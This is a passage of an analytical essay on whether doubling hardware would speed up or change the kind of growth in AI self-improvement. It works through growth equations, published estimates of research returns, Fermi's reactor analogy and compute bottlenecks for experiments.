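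*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collected records of performance and computing power in five fields and found that computing power had to grow exponentially for performance to improve linearly. The paper's figures are for a tenfold increase in computing power, and the last column below converts them to a single doubling.

| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Gain per doubling |
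|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 73 Elo points |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 74 Elo points |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2 points |
| Three-day weather forecasts | a third of a degree | a tenth of a degree |
| BP's success rate in drilling for oil | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points |

In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 73 points above an opponent can expect to score about 60% in a long match. A chess program on doubled hardware would therefore beat the same program on the original hardware fairly regularly, but it would be only modestly stronger.

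These figures probably overstate how much hardware contributed on its own. The later programs in the records ran on faster machines and also had better code, and the two effects are hard to separate statistically. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess strength to computing power, but they also cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, which had far less power than Deep Blue. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 Elo points from a tenfold increase in speed, or 60 per doubling.

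The software also has to be able to use the extra hardware. Many Go programs of the 1990s relied on handwritten rules and gained little from a faster computer. In the mid-2000s, programmers adopted a method that judges a move by playing out many random continuations of the game, and extra computing power then improved the programs steadily. Similarly, a second machine could be nearly useless to the first system until a new version of its software can use the added computing power.

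### Does twice the hardware do more than twice as much?

Two machines that work separately can do at most twice the work of one. Joining them into a larger system is better only if the result is worth more than two of the originals. AI Impacts' *Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* sets out the general question of whether performance rises more or less than proportionally with hardware.

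If performance rises more than in proportion to hardware, then as soon as an AI can match a person for the same cost, a machine twice as expensive can do more than two people. The first AI to match people for the same cost might be very large, costing as much as a thousand people and doing the work of a thousand, while an AI costing as much as one person was still useless. If performance rises less than in proportion, the owners do better with many smaller copies than with one large system.

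Thorstad thinks the evidence clearly shows that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He points to the results in chess, Go and the other fields. He adds that the number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

That argument depends on the choice of measure. Elo is a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A gain of 73 points multiplies the odds by about 1.5, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds. Measured by the odds, chess strength grows roughly as computing power raised to the 0.6, which is much better than the Elo scale suggests but still less than proportional. Thorstad invites his opponents to propose measures that show exponential growth. The odds of winning are such a measure, but they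 still don't show that one machine with doubled hardware is worth more than two of the original machines.

AI Impacts gives a hypothetical case in which one larger system would be better than two machines sharing work. Suppose every doubling of hardware adds 20 points of IQ, which is a modest gain on that scale. If a mind 20 points above the cleverest person could solve scientific problems that thousands of scientists had failed to solve, the last doubling would be worth more than thousands of extra researchers. In OpenAI's account of its mathematical results, the breakthroughs similarly began with one upgrade to a better model. But that upgrade involved better methods as well as more compute, so it doesn't show what doubling the hardware alone would have done.

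The better arrangement here is the one that produces more useful AI research per month. One larger system is unlikely to beat two smaller ones at routine work, which the smaller ones can already do. It has a better chance when the research depends on an idea that a smaller system would never have, however many times it tried.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Most experiments with teams of agents have used a handful, but an OpenAI project in 2026 used far more. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and mathematicians had long wondered whether a smoothly moving fluid could develop infinite speeds. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the company's AI had proved that this can happen. The proof allows for a smooth outside force on the fluid and comes with a version that a computer can check.

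About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens and exchanged 2.7 million messages, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Each agent averaged about 41 tokens a second, close to the 50 assumed for the first system, but sent only about three messages an hour, or one for every 48,000 tokens it wrote. The agents therefore spent most of their time working alone, which may be how such a large team avoided the heavy overhead of discussion that small teams faced in the experiments.

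The project combined all the uses of extra hardware. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* describes several teams of agents trying different strategies, so OpenAI was paying for separate attempts as well as dividing the work. It also had a better model than before. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that a "step change" in its internal model's performance was one reason for the project. The other was a rumour that somebody had already solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. The rumour grew out of work by two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had spent almost a year on related equations with AI assistance. They dispute OpenAI's account of who deserves credit. Their breakthrough in August shows that a very small team could also make progress, though it needed more time.

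A large team of agents can evidently work together for days and produce something important. But the project doesn't show what half as many agents would have achieved. If the Navier–Stokes proof came from one lucky attempt among thousands, 5,000 agents might have needed about 176 hours. If most of the 88 hours went on steps that had to be done in order, they might have finished almost as soon as 10,000 did. OpenAI had earlier used nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours on a related problem about the Euler equations, but that problem was easier, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much the extra agents helped. A cluster like the one in the worked example could run 35 times as many agents as OpenAI used, so a shortage of chips probably didn't limit the size of the team.

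## Whether a second machine changes the speed or the kind of growth

Each improvement in AI software helps to find the next one, so a second machine might both speed up the work and turn progress that would have stalled into progress that keeps accelerating. Economists have equations for research that builds on its own results, which can be used to check whether this would happen.

### The growth equation

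Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, builds the simplest version from two quantities. C is the compute that runs AI researchers. A is the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research labour each unit of compute supplies. The total amount of AI labour is:

L = C × A

Doubling either quantity gives the owners the equivalent of twice as many researchers. The speed at which A rises then follows an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

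dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left side is the increase in efficiency per unit of time, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The parallel exponent, λ, is at most 1. Doubling the researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ = 1 and 1.41 if λ = 0.5. The gain is usually less than twofold because researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β.

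Replacing L with C × A gives the equation for an AI that does its own research:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the AI has twice as much labour, which multiplies its growth rate by 2^λ. But it has also used up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. There are three possible results:

- If λ is less than β, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and growth is slower than exponential.
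- If λ equals β, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential.
- If λ is greater than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and growth is faster than exponential. In this equation, A then reaches infinity on a definite date.

Ord doesn't expect anything to become infinite. He takes the date as a sign that the equation must stop applying some time before it.

### What doubling the hardware does

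The time needed to climb from one level of efficiency, A₀, to a higher one, A₁, is:

t = (1 / δC^λ) × ∫ dA / A^(1+λ−β), taken from A₀ to A₁

Compute, C, appears only as a factor in front of the integral, so doubling it divides the time between any two levels by 2^λ. An increase that takes 12 months on one machine takes 8.5 months on two if λ = 0.5, and 6 months if λ = 1. The exponent on A does not depend on C, so growth that slows down on one machine also slows down on two.

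The table shows this for λ = 0.5 and three values of β. In each case the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months on one machine. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| β | Tenth doubling, one machine | All ten doublings, one machine | All ten doublings, two machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 57 months | 295 months | 209 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 120 months | 85 months |
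| 0.25 | 2.5 months | 62 months | 44 months |

The second machine cuts every total time by 29%. The rate at which ideas get harder, β, matters more, because one machine with β = 0.25 finishes well before two machines with β = 0.5.

A constant change in speed can open a large gap between two projects. In the exponential case, one machine makes its software 1,000 times as efficient in ten years, while two machines make theirs 18,000 times as efficient. If new ideas quickly become harder to find, the gap stays small. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, efficiency eventually grows as the square of time, and the project with two machines stays about twice as efficient as the other.

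The second machine also has to arrive early to have its full effect. If it arrives six months into a 12-month climb and λ = 0.5, the remaining six months shrink to 4.2, and the whole climb takes 10.2 months instead of the 8.5 it would take with both machines from the start.

### Estimates of λ and β

Researchers estimate these exponents from the history of human research. If the number of researchers and the efficiency of AI software have both grown at steady rates, the benefit of extra researchers must have just balanced the growing difficulty of ideas. That means λ times the growth rate of researchers equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging this gives:

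λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of researchers

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86. Their ratio, λ/β, is 1.07, just above the level at which growth accelerates.

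Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers several kinds of AI. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses data on computer vision. In 2024, Erdil and colleagues used data on computer chess. Forethought gave a range but no central value.

| Source | Kind of software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
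|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Forethought | Several kinds of AI | – | 1–4 |

Most of the ranges for λ/β include 1, so the evidence doesn't show whether growth would speed up or slow down. The data are also poor, as Ho and Whitfill stress. The four estimates of efficiency growth that Tadepalli combines run from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. Using only the lowest would make λ/β about 0.1, and growth would slow sharply.

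The ratio λ/β determines the kind of growth, but knowing it isn't enough to decide whether to buy a second machine, because the time the machine saves depends on λ alone. If the ratio is 1.2, the second machine could cut a 12-month climb to 7.9 months (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) or to 9.7 months (λ = 0.3, β = 0.25). Telling these cases apart would require suddenly changing the number of researchers and watching how the pace of progress responded. A commenter on Davidson and Houlden's work said they saw no justification for its estimate of how much parallel labour helps. For copies of one AI, λ could well be lower than for people, because copies with the same weights tend to fail on the same problems.

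Software efficiency growing at 0.92 a year doubles in nine months, so doubling the hardware adds roughly as much labour as nine months of recent software progress. Doubling the hardware is slightly better, because buying chips doesn't use up any of the easy ideas for improving software.

### An older model with a 55-year doubling time

*Why AI may not foom* contains a simpler model, in which the speed of improvement is proportional to both software quality, u, and hardware, h:

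du/dt = r × h × u

The constant r stands for how easy improvements are to find. In Ord's notation, λ and β both equal 1 here, which means that the copies share work perfectly and the growing difficulty of ideas exactly cancels the growing labour.

The essay supposes that AI research began in 2000 and that in 2080 it produces a system as good as all the world's AI researchers together. It measures software quality, u, in years of research, so u is then 80 and rising by 1 a year, the same rate the researchers achieve. A growth rate of 1/80 a year gives a doubling time of 80 × ln 2, or about 55 years (the essay gives 58). Doubling the hardware halves this to about 28 years.

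The argument is right that an AI equal to the world's researchers would at first progress only as fast as they do. But the 55-year doubling time depends on when AI research is taken to have begun. If it began in 1956, the usual date, u would be 124 and the doubling time 86 years. Years of research are also an odd measure of quality. Human researchers have recently doubled the efficiency of AI software about every nine months, although this required a fast-growing workforce.

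Commenters attacked the assumption that twice the hardware means twice the intelligence. One reply was that a machine twice as fast would still solve the same problem in half the time. A commenter answered that this doesn't help much with most problems, citing the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. The commenter argued that, in the worst case, doubling the hardware lets a computer handle 1,001 cities instead of 1,000.

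Both points are right and compatible. Suppose each improvement takes twice as much searching as the last, and the improvements don't speed up the search. Two machines find each improvement in half the time, but on any given date they are only one improvement ahead of a single machine.

### One purchase or a habit of buying

The essay also suggests using half of the AI's capacity to earn money for more hardware. This would change the result, because C would no longer be fixed.

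Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, illustrates the difference between a one-time gain and exponential growth with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends all of it. A friend persuades him to invest, and he buys one bond that pays $500 a year. His income rises to $100,500 and stays there. It would grow exponentially only if he kept reinvesting what he earned from the bond. Similarly, a second machine provides a one-time gain unless its work pays for a third.

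The same distinction appears in the growth equation. Suppose better software lets the owners buy more hardware, so that C rises in proportion to A^φ. The exponent on A becomes:

1 + λ + λφ − β

With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75, growth on fixed hardware slows down. Growth becomes exponential if φ = 0.5, meaning the owners add 41% more hardware each time the software doubles in efficiency, and it accelerates if they add more. Repeated purchases can therefore change the kind of growth, provided chip makers can supply the hardware.

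Yudkowsky guesses that Intel's engineers would hardly benefit from computers ten years ahead of their time, perhaps doubling the power of chips every 17 months instead of every 18. He then imagines engineers who are themselves programs running on the chips they design. Six doublings would make the chips 64 times as powerful and let the engineers work 64 times as fast. This is the case where λ = 1, in which hardware has its greatest possible effect on speed. It applies because each engineer thinks faster, whereas a second machine mostly adds copies that think at the old speed.

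### Fermi's pile

The opposing view is that self-improvement has a threshold, and a little more hardware can push an AI past it. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons. Some escape from the pile, and others split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from each split atom that split another. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th layer in place and the control rods pulled far enough out, k reached 1.0006, and the activity doubled every two minutes. He let the pile run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

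After n generations, the activity is k^n times its starting level. With k = 1.0006 it doubles in about 1,155 generations, and with k = 0.9994 it halves in about the same number. This is why 57 layers behaved very differently from 56.

A reader of Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* asked whether AI has a critical mass too, perhaps the intelligence of one AI researcher or of all of them together. A second machine would act like the 57th layer of Fermi's atomic pile only if more hardware raised the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to, as more uranium raised the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to.

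Size matters in the pile because neutrons escape through the surface, and a bigger pile has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share escapes. The growth equation has no corresponding effect. Its closest equivalent to k is λ/β, the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of research effort produces, and that ratio is the same on one machine as on two.

Unlike Fermi's pile, an AI very close to the threshold would run out of possible improvements before tiny differences could add up. Suppose β = 0.5 and compare λ/β = 0.9994 with λ/β = 1.0006. Each doubling of efficiency takes about 0.02% longer than the last in the first case and about 0.02% less time in the second. Forethought's rough estimate that software could improve a trillionfold leaves room for only 40 doublings, over which the doubling time would change by less than 1% in either direction. Tiny differences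 had time to add up in the pile because it went through hundreds of generations a minute.

Yudkowsky himself called the analogy inexact. Neutrons repeat the same step, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. *Why AI may not foom* adds that the analogy gives no timescale, and that a mind without a new insight can continue with slower, more exhaustive search.

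### Where a hardware threshold could exist

The growth equation might leave out something that does create a threshold, such as a fixed overhead. If 315,000 of the first system's 350,000 copies are needed for work that doesn't grow with the hardware, such as serving existing customers and watching for faults, only 35,000 remain for research. A second machine adds 350,000 more and raises the number of researchers elevenfold, which multiplies the speed of research by 3.3 if λ = 0.5. If the fixed work took up all 350,000 copies, no research could begin until the second machine was added.

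This threshold is real, but it matters only if the overhead uses up nearly all of the first machine. The owners can also move the threshold by turning customers away. If more efficient software reduces the number of chips this overhead needs, the advantage of a second machine shrinks as the AI improves.

The first system might also get stuck at a level where it can find no further improvements. In the growth equation, hardware multiplies the speed of progress, so doubling the hardware has no effect when that speed is zero. The second machine would help only if it made the AI more capable directly, for example by training a larger model that could find improvements the first system could not.

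Some evidence suggests that software progress depends on large machines in this way. Tadepalli cites a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which 2,700-fold came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. Training compute grew by four to five times a year over roughly the same period, which is more than 20 doublings. Spread evenly over those doublings, the 2,700-fold gain is about half a doubling of efficiency per doubling of compute.

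If that rate held for the first system, a second machine used for training would make the software about 1.4 times as efficient, on top of the extra labour it supplied. This gain is useful, but it happens only once and doesn't change the exponent on A. It would get a stalled system moving again only if one more doubling of hardware were enough to overcome the obstacle. We can't rule out such obstacles from the historical record, because hardware grew throughout the period and would have allowed researchers to overcome them.

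*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, considers a more worrying version of Fermi's story, in which the rising activity itself pushed k from 1.0006 to 1.02. The activity would then have doubled every 35 generations, too fast for anyone to shut the pile down by hand. The AI equivalent is a process in which each improvement raises the return on the next, as when software profits pay for more chips. A second machine can start that process only if its work keeps paying for more hardware.

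### Efficiency and capability

Ord's equation treats AI labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, on this view, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. His own model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the output per unit of compute on those tasks, and it includes doing them better as well as with less compute.

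Tadepalli shows that growth keeps accelerating on fixed hardware only if the AI's efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the AI does its own tasks ever faster but still waits for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of compute has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

The amount of hardware appears in neither condition, which agrees with Ord's equation. But the tasks that only people can do reduce the effect of a second machine on speed. Let α be the share of tasks that AI can do and H the number of human researchers. However much compute the owners have, they can't get more research than the equivalent of:

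H / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)) researchers

Here σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ is 0.61, which makes the outer exponent about 2.6. With 1,000 human researchers and 90% of tasks automated, the limit is about 370,000 researchers.

The next table applies the model to a company with 1,000 human researchers and 350,000 copies, each as productive as a person on the tasks it can do. The last column again assumes λ = 0.5.

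| Share of tasks that AI can do | Extra research capacity from a second machine | Time for a 12-month climb |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 11.9 months |
| 90% | 33% | 10.4 months |
| 99% | 96% | 8.6 months |

A second machine therefore has almost no effect when people must do half of the tasks, and almost its full effect when they do only 1%. The first system can do most research tasks but perhaps not all of them, so any row in the lower half of the table could apply.

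Which limit will matter more in the long run depends on how quickly each improves. For capability, Tadepalli uses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. He attributes 46% of the trend to better software and the rest to more compute, and counts only the software part.

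The resulting return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and each has to exceed 1 for growth to keep accelerating. Both do in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which vary the inputs across their plausible ranges. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, since the data are weak and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

In the 80% of simulations where efficiency has the lower return, hardware keeps its full effect in the long run, and doubling it multiplies the speed by 2^λ. In the other 20%, human work becomes the main obstacle, and the benefit of a second machine approaches zero.

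### How long each round takes

Both models treat improvement as continuous, but an AI can't benefit from a better version of itself until that version is finished. Ord calls the time needed to make it the generation time, by analogy with populations and nuclear reactions. A new way of printing chips takes decades, a new training method takes months, and changing the software around a model can take seconds. The quickest improvements probably run out soon if the model itself stays the same.

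When growth comes in rounds, it is much harder for A to become infinite on a definite date. Each round adds a finite amount, so infinitely many rounds would have to fit into a finite time. This requires the lengths of the rounds, T₁, T₂, T₃, …, to have a finite sum. The gains from the rounds must also add up without limit.

Yudkowsky's 1996 sum, 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, is finite because each round takes half as long as the one before. Ord traces the same calculation to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If the rounds instead last 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, they shorten too slowly and the total time grows without limit.

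If every round takes at least a week, there are at most 52 rounds in a year. Even an AI that squared its ability in every round, from 2 to 4 to 16 to 256, would have an enormous but finite ability at the end of that year. Ord concludes that growth can easily be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite time. In the continuous equation, by contrast, growth always reaches infinity at a finite time when λ is greater than β.

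A second machine might halve the length of every round, which would turn Yudkowsky's four years into two. But if the rounds' total time grows without limit, it still does when every round is halved, so the extra hardware can't create a vertical asymptote where there was none.

In practice, a second machine would shorten only part of each round. Suppose that making a new version takes 100 days of training, plus 20 days of testing and decisions that more chips can't speed up. Suppose also that better algorithms halve the training time with each new version, which Forethought suggests might continue for a while. Ten rounds then take about 400 days on one machine and 300 on two. The second machine saves 50 days in the first round, 25 in the second and about two hours in the tenth, when a round takes about 20 days with one machine or two.

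Ord expects something similar for self-improvement as a whole. Growth would accelerate while AI replaced human work and shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, growth would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off as improvements ran out. In the steady phase, a second machine would help only if it made each round more productive.

The early stages could look the same whether the rounds of improvement kept getting shorter or were about to stop doing so. An AI that improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be growing faster than exponentially, but those figures alone don't show that it is heading for a vertical asymptote. Ord therefore suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training new models.

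## When experiments run short of compute

The growth equation includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, but testing their ideas takes compute too. A second machine can therefore run more researchers or more experiments, and the two may not be equally useful.

Experiments vary widely in how much compute they use. One of the smallest is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024, in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. If the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, a two-minute run takes about 4 × 10^17 operations. Training the model in the earlier worked example takes 6 × 10^25, so an experiment only 1% as large would still use more than a million times as much compute as a speedrun.

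Suppose each of the 350,000 copies on the first machine comes up with one idea, and the owners then use the whole machine to test them. If each test were the size of a speedrun, the machine could test all the ideas in under six hours. If each test were 1% the size of the full training run, it would occupy the machine for a day, and testing all the ideas would take about 960 years.

Most ideas also fail. METR, which measures how long a task AI can complete, interviewed two of the speedrun's most active contributors, who had spent most of their time on changes that didn't work. METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took roughly 16 hours of human work.

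### How labour and experiments combine

A production function is a formula that gives the output of a process for any amounts of its inputs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard one from economics, with equal weights on the two inputs:

Y = (0.5 L^ρ + 0.5 K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here L is research labour, whether from people or AI, K is experiment compute, and Y is the pace of software progress. All three start at 1. ρ measures how well one input can substitute for the other. If ρ = 1, they are interchangeable and Y is their average. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = √(LK), so doubling either input always raises the pace by 41%. When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can raise the pace, and if ρ is extremely negative, Y is roughly equal to the smaller of the two.

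A negative ρ also limits how fast progress can go. With K fixed at 1, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If ρ = −0.2, the speed of progress approaches a limit of 0.5^(−5), or 32, times the original speed. No number of AI researchers, however clever, could exceed that limit without more compute for experiments.

| ρ | Pace with 4 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
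|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 32 | no limit |
| −0.1 | 2.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 1.9 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |

The results in the first column hardly depend on ρ, so a lab could quadruple its research labour without learning much about whether it will face a bottleneck later.

### Where to put the second machine

With ρ = −0.2 again, and labour and experiment compute both equal to 1, doubling either raises the pace by about 40%. If AI has multiplied research labour by 1,000 while experiment compute has stayed at 1, doubling labour raises the pace by only about 14%, whereas doubling compute raises it by about 73%.

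With L = 1,000, L^ρ is about 0.25 while K^ρ is still 1, so experiments account for 80% of the sum in the formula's brackets. A 1% increase in experiment compute therefore speeds up progress by about 0.8%, while a 1% increase in labour speeds it up by about 0.2%.

Doubling both inputs doubles Y whatever the value of ρ. If copies also duplicate one another's work, all these gains shrink. With a parallel exponent of 0.5, doubling the labour in the second case adds 7% to the pace, doubling the experiments adds 31%, and doubling both adds 41%, as it does in the growth equation.

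Adding a second, identical machine can more than double one input. If the owners have split the first machine evenly between researchers and experiments, devoting all of the second to either one triples that input. The table leaves out the parallel exponent.

| Use of the second machine | Gain if L = 1 and K = 1 | Gain if L = 1,000 and K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All researchers | 68% | 22% |
| Half researchers, half experiments | 100% | 100% |
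| All experiments | 68% | 136% |

The best division follows from requiring that the last chip add equally to progress in either use. If a given amount of compute supplies *a* units of labour when it runs researchers and one unit of K when it runs experiments, then:

compute for researchers / compute for experiments = a^(ρ/(1−ρ))

With a = 1,000 and ρ = −0.2, the ratio is 0.32, so the owners should use about 24% of their compute for researchers and 76% for experiments. Owners who began with an even split should therefore give nearly all of the second machine to experiments. Before the second machine arrived, they could have gained 18% just by dividing the first one better.

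If ρ = 0, an even split is best however productive the AI researchers become. If ρ is positive, the owners should shift compute towards the researchers as they improve. The best use of the second machine therefore depends on the sign of ρ, and how labs have divided their spending may provide evidence of that sign.

### What the labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for this evidence in the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to wages, a lab that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. Labour can replace experiments fairly easily if σ is above 1, but not if it is below 1.

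Whitfill and Wu first compared compute per researcher with the price of compute relative to wages, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They estimated σ = 2.58, or a ρ of about 0.6, which implies no speed limit.

They then allowed for the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. In this version, the second input is the number of such experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

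A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, a lab with a constant staff uses 100 times as much of it for research, and its largest training run also grows 100-fold. If we count raw compute, a tenfold fall in relative price led to a hundredfold rise in use, so σ = 2. If we count near-frontier experiments, each one now uses 100 times as much compute and therefore costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the lab runs as many per researcher as before. It has not replaced any of them with labour despite the higher price, so σ = 0.

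The choice between the two versions matters a great deal for takeoff. If σ is above 1, software progress on fixed hardware keeps accelerating when λ is greater than β, as in the growth equation. If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if ideas become *easier* to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ equals 1 and the weights are equal, λ has to be more than twice β for progress to keep accelerating.

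The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab always spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they say the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate uses better data, but if raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate of σ, and it changed completely.

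### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Before these estimates existed, sceptics relied on figures from manufacturing. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that put σ at about 0.7 for labour and capital, or ρ at about −0.4. It argued that, with these values, a software-only takeoff would stall before efficiency had risen tenfold. Forethought calculated that they would cap the pace of progress at about six times today's.

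Forethought doubts that numbers from factories apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, so using them to predict the effect of a thousandfold change means extrapolating far beyond the data. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. When eight AI researchers were asked how much faster progress would be if everyone in a lab were as good as its best employee, their median answer was six times.

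Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. Reorganising might take a factory years, but AI researchers who think quickly might need only days.

Forethought also considers a limit of ten times today's pace implausibly low, given what unlimited talent could do with the same chips. Researchers could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early, choose ideas more carefully and make every layer of the software faster. This argument relies on the judgement of AI researchers rather than on measurements, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept the low limit.

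A more fundamental objection is that K should count experiments instead of chips. If better software halves the compute needed to train a model to a given standard, a lab can run twice as many experiments at that standard on the same hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites a historical rate of about threefold a year for the fall in compute needed to reach a given ability. Its own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which includes later stages of training, found a fall of 16 to 60 times a year. Even at the threefold rate, a lab with fixed hardware could run nine times as many experiments at a given standard after two years.

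This point can reverse the conclusion. Suppose λ = 0.5, β = 0.4 and ρ = −0.2, with hardware fixed and labour and experiments both starting at 1. If doubling software efficiency doubles only the labour, the growth rate falls by about 10%, because ideas have become harder to find and the extra labour doesn't fully compensate. If it also doubles the number of useful experiments, the growth rate rises by about 7%.

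Sceptics answer that experiments of a fixed standard become less useful as models improve. A lab that wants to know what works at the frontier has to test near the frontier. More efficient software doesn't make that easier, because the lab will also use it to train a more advanced model. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, these two effects cancel out, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

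Forethought replies that if near-frontier experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed over the past decade. The largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of these experiments that anyone could run fell sharply, but progress didn't slow.

The speedrun shows, in Forethought's favour, that at least some ideas that work on eight chips also work on thousands. METR (2026) notes that one contribution to the speedrun was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training, and that developers later used it in the far larger models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2.

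The benefit of other ideas depends heavily on scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that, to match a Transformer, an LSTM would need about 6 times as much compute for models trained with 10^15 operations, 28 times at 10^17, and by extrapolation 91 times at the scale of the Transformer's introduction in 2017. If the trend between the first two figures continues downwards, the factor at 10^13 operations would be only about 1.3. A lab that screened ideas at that scale might have rejected the Transformer as a minor improvement.

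This also weakens the argument from the past decade. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that larger training runs may be driving what looks like progress in algorithms, since most of the decade's gains in training efficiency came from innovations that depend on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) had already found that language models improved more from growth in compute than from better algorithms. Progress may have stayed fast despite the shortage of near-frontier experiments because the models kept growing, which they couldn't do on fixed hardware.

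A lab can get round some of this by testing an idea at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend. In the Transformer's case, the rise from 6 to 28 would have been a strong hint. AI researchers could also work on better extrapolation without many chips. Whitfill and Wu's second version accounts for extrapolation with a factor for how small an experiment can be and still be informative. A fixed factor doesn't affect whether growth accelerates, but one that kept improving would ease the compute limit.

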